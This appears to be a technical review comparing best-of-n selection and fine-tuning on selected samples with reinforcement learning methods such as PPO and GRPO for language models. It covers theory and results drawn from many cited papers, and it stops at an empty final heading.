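Best-of-n does much worse when a few answers are worth far more than all the others. If one sample in a thousand is a brilliant solution and the rest are about equally mediocre, best-of-64 finds the brilliant one 6% of the time. A tilted policy with the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, would produce it about 56% of the time, because tilting can multiply a sample's probability by far more than 64.

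Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, study a simplified setting in which the model draws every token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. They prove that as the texts get longer, best-of-n with n = e^Δ approaches π*, the optimal policy for a KL budget of Δ. Real language models violate the independence assumption, since each token depends on the ones before it. The paper also proves, without either assumption, that any policy that stays within the KL budget and earns nearly the optimal reward must be nearly the same as π*. Mroueh bounds the distance between the two policies for finite n and bounded rewards, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so it is of little use when the penalty is weak.

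### Other selection rules

Every selection rule that favours higher rewards solves some version of the reinforcement learning problem. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) prove this for their GRAFT framework in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*. Accepted samples follow the base distribution multiplied by the probability of acceptance, so they are optimal for a reward equal to β times the logarithm of that probability. Keeping every correct answer corresponds to a reward of 0 for correct answers and minus infinity for wrong ones. Removing duplicates adds a bonus for answers that the model gives less often. Their experiments used image and molecule generators, for which the KL penalty is very hard to compute, but selection applies the penalty without computing it.

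Suppose a developer instead uses a threshold rule, drawing until an answer lands in the top quarter of base samples. This takes four draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues' formulas give a win rate of 87.5% at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-n at the same divergence wins about 91% of the time but needs about ten draws. With four draws it wins only 80%. Best-of-n therefore wins more often for a given KL divergence, but a developer who is short of computing power and not too worried about drift might reasonably prefer the threshold, which wins more often for a given number of draws.

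Accepting each sample with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, reproduces π* exactly but rejects most samples. If rewards follow a bell curve that stops 4σ above the average, matching the 3.17 nats of best-of-64 means accepting about one sample in a thousand.

### Repeating a small selection

Repeated selection is much cheaper in theory than one large selection. A base sample scores below y with probability F(y), so the best of n draws scores below y with probability F(y)ⁿ. If fine-tuning imitates best-of-n perfectly, that is also the share of the new model's samples that score below y. Selecting the best of n from the new model raises the share to the nth power again, which gives F(y)^(n²). After k rounds it is

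F(y)^(n^k),

exactly as for one round of best-of-n^k from the base model. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore match best-of-64 with 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. Six rounds of best-of-2 would also take 12 samples, but twice as many training runs.

Real rounds of fine-tuning fall far short of perfect imitation. If imitation were perfect, ten rounds of best-of-8 would match best-of-a-billion. But after the 15–18 rounds of Dong and colleagues' RAFT experiments, the trained model's average reward was still below that of the best of eight answers from the untrained model, which a single perfect round would have matched.

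A model fine-tuned on best-of-n winners falls short of best-of-n sampling mainly because the training file holds only one or a few winners per prompt, too few for the model to recover the whole distribution. It has to infer from other prompts what made them win. Training hard enough to memorise the winners would help on those prompts but might do little for new ones. The losses also compound over rounds. If each round of best-of-4 achieves only what a perfect best-of-2 would, three rounds amount to best-of-8 instead of best-of-64. The model's answers also become more alike, so the next selection has less variety to choose from. A large effective n also magnifies any errors in the reward.

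Sessa and colleagues show that repeating best-of-n imitation can work when the imitation is better. They trained a T5 model to summarise news articles, using a stronger loss than plain supervised fine-tuning. Models trained to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 sampling from the original model levelled off, and those with smaller n did so sooner. Models trained to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 sampling from a regularly updated copy kept improving, and their reward at a given KL divergence was about the same as that of the other models.

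### When answers are only right or wrong

With a verifier, fine-tuning on correct samples is itself a form of policy-gradient training. Let s again be the probability of a correct answer, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since s is the sum of π(y) over the correct answers,

∇ ln s = (1/s) · Σ ∇π(y) = Σ (π(y)/s) · ∇ ln π(y),

where both sums run over correct answers only. The fractions π(y)/s are the probabilities of the policy's answers after someone has discarded the wrong ones. The right-hand side is therefore the average of ∇ ln π(y) over correct samples, and that is exactly the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on those samples moves the weights. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this argument to show that the method climbs the logarithm of the success probability.

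REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies ∇ ln π(y) by the reward and averages over all samples. Wrong answers have zero reward and contribute nothing, so the result is the gradient of s, the probability of a right answer. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(s(1 − s)) when answers are scored only as right or wrong. With many samples per prompt, it therefore follows the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√s).

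On a single prompt, all three therefore push the weights in the same direction on average. They differ in how strongly they push:

| Success rate on the prompt | REINFORCE | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 |

Fine-tuning on correct samples concentrates on the hardest prompts, while GRPO also gives heavy weight to those the model has nearly mastered. Their updates have the same average direction, even though GRPO actively lowers the probability of wrong answers and fine-tuning ignores them. This is because the probabilities add up to 1, so raising the total for correct answers always lowers the total for wrong ones. Using the wrong answers does reduce the random variation in each GRPO update, which an average doesn't show.

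The figures in the last column assume unlimited samples. With M samples, a prompt that yields no correct answer contributes nothing. The strength then becomes (1 − (1 − s)^M)/s, which is never more than M. At a success rate of 5%, the strength is 3.7 with four samples and 19.2 with 64.

They also assume that every prompt has the same total weight in the training file. If the developer keeps every correct answer and weights them all equally, easy prompts have more examples, and the method follows the gradient of s, as REINFORCE does. A cap on the number of answers per problem, such as the limit of 10 in ReST-EM, lies somewhere in between. The way the file weights prompts therefore changes the objective that training maximises.

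The equivalence is exact only for samples from the current policy. When a developer uploads a file, the service takes many training steps on answers from a slightly older model, and the answers become a little more out of date with each step. PPO and GRPO also usually limit each update and add a KL penalty, and Davis and Recht leave both out of their analysis.

They see no clear reason to prefer any one of these objectives. A model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise all of them. The choice matters when limited model capacity or too few training steps force a trade-off between prompts.

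### Estimating the optimum before training

The optimal policy π* is a reweighted version of the base model, so it is possible to estimate its reward without training it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, built an estimator on this idea. A developer draws m answers to a prompt from the base model, scores them and gives answer i the weight

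w_i = e^(r_i/β) / Σ_j e^(r_j/β).

The estimates are then

gain in reward = Σ w_i r_i − (average of the r_i)

KL = (Σ w_i r_i)/β − ln(average of the e^(r_i/β)).

Suppose the four Copernicus answers, with scores of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, each made up a quarter of the base model's samples. With β = 0.25, their weights are 0.66, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.01. The average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.88, at a KL divergence of 0.50 nats from the base model. No training method could raise the average reward further without a larger KL divergence. Repeating the calculation on the same samples for other values of β gives the highest possible average reward at each KL divergence.

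Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences from π* to π₀ and from π₀ to π*. They present this as a correction to the belief that gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence. When rewards follow a bell curve, though, the formula reduces to σ√(2 · KL), so the gain does grow with the square root.

The estimator needs only samples and their scores, so a developer can use it without access to gradients. The developer can also predict side effects by using the same weights to average a second score, such as length, which shows how that score would change under a policy optimised for the first.

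About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough to estimate most of the curve. With 10 or 100, the estimates were too low and the curve stopped early, because a KL divergence estimated from m samples cannot exceed ln m, which is 4.6 nats for 100 samples and 6.9 for 1,000.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO with the estimated limit on two tasks. One was giving safe answers to prompts that invite harmful ones, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. The other was summarising Reddit posts, with the one-billion-parameter model Pythia. They let n go up to 10,000 and tried 13 settings of each reinforcement learning algorithm on the first task and 15 on the second. The largest gains in reward were:

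| | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit at every KL divergence, and both reinforcement learning algorithms stayed well below it. The 0.214 for PPO comes from a run so noisy that the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

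The researchers estimated the limit from 10,000 samples per prompt. As β shrinks, their estimate approaches the highest reward among those samples. Best-of-10,000 is also the highest of 10,000 rewards, so the two had to end up close together at the far end of the curve. The agreement at moderate KL divergences is better evidence that best-of-n is close to the limit, and it fits the calculation for bell curves.

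The result also doesn't show that selection is a better way to train a model than reinforcement learning. Best-of-n ran at answering time, with up to 10,000 draws for one answer, while the PPO and GRPO models answered once. A trained model also has to use one set of weights for all prompts, unlike best-of-n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the trained models' shortfall to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Some of it may instead come from the ordinary difficulty of fitting any policy into a network, which would also affect a model trained on selected answers. They did not train such a model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

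Both models are also small by current standards. The comparison holds KL divergence equal, which is right for a developer whose main worry is losing the base model's other abilities. A developer who would accept more drift for more reward, or who can't generate thousands of samples, would want a different comparison.

### Training a policy to imitate best-of-n

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is supervised fine-tuning on the samples it selects. This minimises KL(π_n‖π), where π_n is the best-of-n policy and π is the model being trained. The divergence is large when π gives low probability to an answer that best-of-n often selects, so training pushes the model to cover all the selected answers. When the model can't fit them exactly, it spreads its probability too widely and also gives some poor answers.

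Two sets of experiments provide evidence that this is a real weakness. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and found that fine-tuning on the winners could not combine a high reward with a low KL divergence. In summarisation experiments by Sessa and colleagues, the model trained only on winners ranked lower against the original model's samples than models whose loss also included the opposite divergence, KL(π‖π_n).

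That opposite divergence is large when π gives answers that best-of-n would almost never return. Minimising it makes the policy avoid bad answers, but the policy may settle on a narrow range of good ones. To minimise it, the training program has to draw samples from the current policy, find out how they rank among samples from the base model, and apply a policy gradient. The three main methods for imitating best-of-n differ largely in how they use the two divergences.

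Variational best-of-n, from Amini and colleagues, minimises only KL(π‖π_n). It estimates F by comparing each new answer with a set of base samples for the same prompt, and trains with PPO. Maximising a simpler version of the objective, (n − 1) · E[ln F] − KL(π‖π₀), worked about as well. This is the reinforcement learning problem that best-of-n solves, with n in place of a penalty strength. In the film-review experiment, the researchers pooled the results of all the trained models. Variational best-of-n produced half of the results that no other result beat on both reward and KL divergence, and also half when they measured win rate instead of reward. Best-of-n at answering time still did better than any trained model.

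BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), from Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted average of both divergences. Its practical version, J-BOND, imitates best-of-2 of an anchor, a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. For each prompt, J-BOND draws two answers from the anchor and one from the policy, then fine-tunes the policy on the better of the anchor's two. The policy's answer receives a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. The value −ln 16 is chosen so that a median answer's average reward equals ln F. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths.

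BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, fine-tunes on the best of n answers and also compares the best with the worst. The formula for π_n gives ln(π_n(y)/π₀(y)) = ln n + (n − 1) ln F(y). For n = 4, ln F averages −0.25 for the best answer and −2.08 for the worst, so this log ratio should differ between them by 3 × 1.83 = 5.5 on average. BoNBoN trains the policy towards that difference. It can work from a fixed file of answers, so it is simpler to run than the other two. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change to other aspects of the text. It did poorly in Amini and colleagues' comparison, supplying only 4% and 7% of the unbeaten results, though there a rival team ran it on a single small task.

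The access that these methods need differs more than their aims do:

| Method | Training material | Lowest level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | The best answer to each prompt | Sampling and uploads |
| BoNBoN | The best and worst answers to each prompt | Gradient steps, for its custom loss |
| Variational best-of-n | New answers from the policy, ranked against base samples | Gradient steps |
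| J-BOND | New answers from the policy and the anchor | The weights, to average them |

A developer who can only upload examples is therefore limited to the version in the first row, which has the weakest results. Where a provider offers DPO, uploading the best and worst answers as pairs comes closest to BoNBoN. However, DPO has no target for the gap between the two answers, so it keeps rewarding a wider gap even past 5.5, the target for best-of-4.

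## Does fine-tuning on selected samples match reinforcement learning in experiments?

Fine-tuning on selected samples comes within a few points of reinforcement learning in most experiments that keep drawing new samples from the latest model. It scored 8 to 11 points lower in a controlled comparison that drew all its samples once, from the base model. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and maths problems that a program can check, so it is weak evidence about tasks where a reward model substitutes for human judgement.

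### The early comparisons

In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT project trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. Best-of-n sampling beat reinforcement learning when both used the same reward model. But best-of-n sampled many answers to each question, while the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote only one, so the result mostly shows the benefit of using more computation when answering.

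In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on two sets of maths word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, using expert iteration or PPO. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. They compared the trained models using one answer per problem from each.

| Test and starting point | Model size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
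|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after supervised training | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| GSM8K, after supervised training | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no supervised training | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, no supervised training | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no supervised training | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| SVAMP, no supervised training | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

Expert iteration clearly beat PPO on SVAMP and matched or slightly beat it on GSM8K. On GSM8K after supervised training, expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, but both took about a day because PPO was slowed by its memory needs. In runs without prior supervised training, Havrilla and colleagues cut expert iteration from 96 samples per question to 4. It then needed no more samples than PPO and scored a few points lower.

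Their explanation is that neither method explored much beyond solutions the model could already produce, so PPO's greater complexity had little chance to help. They also note that PPO did better in earlier studies where the reward came from a model of human preferences. PPO's update limits and KL penalty, which expert iteration lacks, offer some protection against a flawed reward.

### Filtering fresh samples

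GRPO has since displaced PPO in much of the research on reasoning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with RAFT, drawing prompts from a pool of about 860,000 maths problems. In each iteration the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained on the correct answers, and GRPO on all of them. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks:

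| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO, repeated | Yes, in pairs | 48.8% | Not reported |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's improvement on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that RAFT is a variant of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0, which makes the similar results less surprising.

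RAFT++ changes the loss used in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the sample, and it clips that ratio so that a single batch cannot move the policy too far. A developer who can only upload examples cannot make these changes, so the relevant row is plain RAFT, and even that used fresher samples than a file-based service would normally allow.

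Which method does better also depends on when training stops. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had dropped quickly. Its samples became less varied, which left it fewer new solutions to learn from. Loosening the upper limit on the ratio kept entropy higher and improved results later in training.

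In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that GRPO is itself a form of filtered supervised fine-tuning. When answers are only right or wrong and every token in an answer shares the same credit, GRPO's objective splits into a part that raises the probability of right answers and a part that lowers the probability of wrong ones. They trained models on each part separately and on both with equal weights, always sampling from the current policy. They tested the models on GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

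| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 22.7% | under 0.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Right and wrong answers | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| Right answers only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

The version whose results are closest to GRPO's also trains on wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that selection alone is enough. Training only on right answers lowered the GSM8K score by three or four points. On Countdown, it scored 18 points below GRPO with the larger model and 6 points above it with the smaller one. With a third model, Llama 3.2 3B, the two methods scored within a point of each other. This reversal suggests that chance or training settings matter a great deal on Countdown.

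Models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer and longer wrong answers, a problem that training only on right answers avoided. Samineni and colleagues attribute this lengthening to the way GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so that each token in a long answer gets a lighter penalty.

### Sampling once from the base model

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, asked whether GRPO's advantage comes from its objective or from the data it uses. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because every answer's reward then equals the group average, so in effect it trains on prompts of middling difficulty. If that filtering explained its advantage, fine-tuning on selected samples should do as well when given the same prompts.

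The task was a counting exercise with a single integer as the answer. In one test problem, the model must take the whole numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, multiply each by 3, take the remainder after division by 7, subtract 9, and give the most frequent result, which is −9. A program can generate any number of these problems and compute their answers, so the verifier makes no mistakes.

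Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The base model first attempted each problem eight times. Chaudhry called a problem easy if at least six attempts succeeded, medium if two to five did, and hard if one or none did. From these came three training sets:

- 100 easy problems
- 100 mixed problems, of which 33 were easy, 33 medium and 34 hard
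- 73 curated problems, the ones in the mixed set that the base model had solved at least once but not every time

For selection, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each problem from the base model, then fine-tuned it on every correct answer after removing exact duplicates. GRPO ran for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of eight problems at every step. Both methods sampled 19,200 answers on the easy and mixed sets, but selection sampled only 14,016 on the curated set.

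To rule out a badly tuned baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for selection on each set, 27 runs in all. GRPO used one published recipe with almost no changes and no tuning. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training set | Selection | GRPO | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
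| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

Chaudhry registered the curated comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the test results. The comparisons agree closely, and the added ones have the advantage of matched sample numbers.

Selection hardly improved on the base model in these scores, which come from greedy decoding. When the models sampled their answers at temperature 1, selection raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, while GRPO reached 70–77%. In a control run, Chaudhry used GRPO to reward the model for finishing with a clearly stated answer, whether or not it was correct, and sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%. Much of selection's gain may therefore have come from the model learning to finish its answers and state them in the expected form, rather than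 from better reasoning.

GRPO gained most on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the models trained by selection solved 23–30%, and the GRPO models solved 41–58%. On easy problems, every method scored between 92% and 97%.

GRPO's models also wrote longer answers, and more of them hit the 4,352-token limit and counted as wrong. Even under the assumptions about these cut-off answers most favorable to selection, GRPO leads by 6 to 8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, GRPO led by 3 to 8 points, but the limit cut off between a quarter and a half of its answers, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that set. A later rerun of the curated models with twice the limit put GRPO 11.5 points ahead on that set.

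The study covers one artificial task, one base model and one way of training it. Chaudhry also lists ways the selection recipe may have been weaker than necessary, and concludes only that GRPO beats this recipe at this budget. The size of the gap still needs explaining, since Xiong and colleagues found a gap of at most 4 points. Four differences between the methods could contribute.

### Stale samples

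Chaudhry's models trained only on answers selected from the base model's samples, while GRPO drew new samples 300 times. To test how much this mattered, Chaudhry ran three rounds of selection on the curated problems, sampling each new round from the latest model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the 10.9-point gap.

That share is rough because the three-round version also trained on about 18% more answers and for 18% more steps. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could also change its score by up to 2.3 points.

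Three rounds are also far fewer than 300. Xiong and colleagues refreshed the samples in every iteration, and plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on one model and 2.5 on the other. Their tasks and models differ from Chaudhry's, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but frequent refreshing probably closes more of the gap with reinforcement learning than three rounds did.

Samples also become outdated within an iteration as the model changes. RAFT++ corrects for this, and its corrections added 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. Using the importance-sampling ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so part of the benefit seems to come from preventing large updates. A developer can partly imitate this with a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the training file.

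### Unused failures

Selection discards wrong answers, while GRPO trains on them too. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured what each kind of answer contributes by training models on MATH's 7,500 training problems with only the right answers, only the wrong answers, or both. They sampled from the current policy throughout.

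With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on right answers gave 74.1% single-attempt accuracy on MATH, compared with 75.7% for training only on wrong answers and 76.3% for GRPO. On two smaller competition sets, AIME 2025 and AMC23, training only on right answers gave the highest single-attempt scores. These results make it unlikely that leaving out wrong answers would by itself explain a 9-point gap in single-attempt accuracy.

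Training on right answers alone worked less well with another model, Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained with its mode for long reasoning switched off. GRPO and training on wrong answers alone each raised the model's score on MATH to about 94%, close to its score with the mode on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to positive examples strengthening whatever the model already tends to do, which can suppress a better approach that it uses less often.

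Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples the first. If the answer is right, the update changes the three tokens' raw scores in the proportions +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. The scores of the other two tokens fall even if those tokens would also have led to a right answer. If the answer is wrong, the signs are reversed, so the sampled token's score falls and the others rise in proportion to their existing probabilities.

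Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones push the policy in the same direction on average, so the difference that Zhu and colleagues found probably comes from training on a limited number of samples. On a problem that the model always solves, training on right answers has no effect on average, but each batch still makes the solutions it happens to contain more likely. Over many batches, rarer solutions can disappear by chance. Training on wrong answers stops once the model no longer produces any.

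Training on wrong answers helps only if the model can already produce better ones some of the time. In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the untrained models almost never found a solution, and training on wrong answers alone left their success rate at zero. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer mostly made other wrong answers more likely.

Xiong and colleagues also found that training on some failures does harm. REINFORCE improved most when they removed prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong, and they concluded that GRPO owes much of its advantage over REINFORCE to ignoring such prompts. Selection ignores them too, because none of their answers enter the training file. However, subtracting each group's average reward also gives every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, and that change alone did not raise the reward, which fits their explanation poorly.

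A developer who can only upload training data has few good ways to use failed samples. One is DPO, but repeated DPO scored 3.5 points below plain RAFT in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. Another is to fine-tune on failures as if they were ordinary examples. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers, taken from an open dataset of the reasoning model R1's output. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 32 points on AIME 2024 and trailed a model trained on correct solutions by 5–10%. The wrong solutions contained useful steps, such as checking earlier work and trying another approach. But they came from a much stronger model, so a model's own failures may be far less useful.

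*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that earlier work found models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A verifier that returns only right or wrong gives both the same score.

### Too many easy examples

Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so most of the training file came from problems that the base model often solved. The 34 hard problems in the 100-problem mixed set provided only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7%. Five problems had no correct answer among their 192 samples. GRPO, by contrast, sampled eight answers each time it drew a problem, and problems that had become too easy stopped affecting the model. By the end of training on the mixed set, 61–70% of its groups of eight had identical rewards and therefore no effect.

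This explanation fits the results well, since 85% of GRPO's improvement on the mixed set came from hard problems. Chaudhry's curated set, which excluded problems that the base model had always or never solved in eight attempts, was a partial test of it. Selection scored 2.7 points lower on this set than on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that the filtering would recover most of GRPO's advantage.

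The curated set was still unbalanced, with 26 easy problems and 14 hard ones, and the easy ones still supplied more answers each. Limiting the number of answers per problem, as ReST-EM does, would address the imbalance directly. In the mixed set, a limit of 20 could have raised the hard problems' share of the file from 7% to as much as 30%. Chaudhry did not try this, but a follow-up experiment could do so without generating new samples.

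### The number of updates

Too little training can't explain the gap. Selection used 1,992 updates on the mixed set, compared with GRPO's 300. On the easy set, it used 6,920 updates and processed nearly four times as many tokens as GRPO, but still finished 8.4 points behind. Longer training at the highest learning rate mostly lowered accuracy on the validation problems.

The learning rate is not a likely explanation either. GRPO's rate was five times selection's on the curated set, but on the easy and mixed sets, selection's best setting used the same rate as GRPO. The difference is that GRPO made each update on new answers, while selection made four or eight passes over the same file.

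Stale samples have the most direct support of the four explanations, and the shortage of hard examples is the most promising one still to test. Discarding failed samples seems to affect the variety of a model's answers more than its accuracy on one attempt. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate these effects. It would select new samples at every step, balance them across problems, and compare the results with GRPO on the same small set of prompts.

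### Reliability and range

A model that scores higher on one attempt after training may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, or it may be solving problems it could not solve before. Researchers distinguish these using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes the model more reliable, its advantage over the base model should shrink as k grows.

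Zhu and colleagues measured pass@k on MATH for up to 256 attempts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 83.7% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 81.6% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 86.9% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 96.7% |

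Training the model only on its own correct answers raised its score by 11 points with one attempt per question but lowered it by 6 points with 256 attempts. The original model was already ahead with four attempts. If a verifier can check answers while the system is in use, the original model would therefore solve more of these problems with eight samples per question.

Reducing the weight of right answers to a tenth gave a better balance, tying for the highest score with one attempt and losing almost nothing with 256 attempts. This method requires a custom loss, so a developer who can only upload examples can't use it.

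Chaudhry's results also suggest that GRPO improved reliability. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems, GRPO's models solved 96–97%, and the models trained by a single round of selection solved 94–96%. GRPO had turned occasional successes into regular ones without increasing the number of problems the model could solve at all. Both Chaudhry and Zhu's team note that Yue and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2025.

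These tests left little room to detect new abilities, though, because a base model that solves 98 problems out of 100 can gain at most two. AIME 2025 leaves more room, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 46.7% of it in 256 attempts. GRPO raised this to 50.0% and the reweighted method to 56.7%. But the test has only 30 problems, so GRPO gained one problem and the reweighted method gained three. A model can also reach a correct integer by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts this makes the base model look more capable than it is.

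Selection does not always narrow what a model can do. Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration raised pass@96 on GSM8K from 72% to 80% for their smaller model after supervised training. Half of that gain may only undo damage from the supervised training, since stopping that training halfway gave 76%. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM also raised pass@k. Both studies retrained the original model in each round, which may have kept the loss of variety from building up, although neither tested this directly.

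None of these experiments settles whether much longer reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Chaudhry's runs lasted 300 steps on at most 100 problems, and Zhu and colleagues used 7,500 problems. A convincing test would need longer training, more varied problems and a test set with many problems the base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

### When the samples come from a reinforcement-learned model

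Some published comparisons make selection look stronger than it is, because the selected answers come from a model that reinforcement learning has already improved. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on maths problems in German and tested it on problems in ten languages:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on supplied solutions | 46.3% |
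| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 66.8% |
| GRPO | 71.5% |

Huang and colleagues drew the samples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning from the model after GRPO had trained it. The 66.8% result therefore shows how much of that model's skill can be transferred through its selected answers. A developer with only the base model could not produce the same training file, so the table does not show that selection alone delivers 88% of GRPO's improvement.

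The gap between 46.3% and 66.8% is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute it to solutions that suit the model's way of working better than supplied ones do. That may be part of the reason, but the two sets of solutions came from different sources and may also have differed in quality. In any such comparison, it helps to check which model wrote the samples before looking at the scores.

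### Training pipelines that use both

Combining fine-tuning on selected samples with reinforcement learning makes the two harder to compare, but it can be useful in building a model. According to its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek trained a model with reinforcement learning, selected good answers from it, fine-tuned the base model afresh on those answers, and then applied reinforcement learning again. Others have since adopted this sequence.

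*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model for robots and other physical agents, credits DeepSeek for its version of this approach. The developers first trained the model on supervised data that included a few tens of thousands of worked examples of reasoning. They then used GRPO, with 16 sampled answers per prompt, to improve its reasoning on tasks with checkable answers.

The improved model then wrote four answers to each question in a much larger pool that previously had only short answers. Each answer had to pass the same reward that GRPO used, and another model checked its reasoning for coherence and repetition. The developers also favoured questions on which the four answers agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely. About a million examples remained after this filtering.

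The developers fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on these examples together with the remaining short answers. They say they did not continue with the GRPO model because reinforcement learning is an expensive way to produce reasoning at scale, and because a model's answers have become narrow by the end of it. Starting again from the pre-trained model is meant to keep the reasoning without narrowing the answers.

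A second stage of reinforcement learning followed. The developers trained one copy of the model on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing to an object, and another on tasks with mostly right-or-wrong rewards, such as multiple-choice questions, then merged the two copies' weights. The finished model averaged 65.6% over 38 benchmarks, 4.4 points above the best competitor of similar size. That score reflects the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the selection stage added.

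Llama 2's training used selection first and then PPO. The newer pipelines start with reinforcement learning to find useful behaviour, then select samples of that behaviour for training. Developers can check and balance these samples and mix them with other data before training a fresh model on them.

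## What can a developer do without access to the model's gradients?

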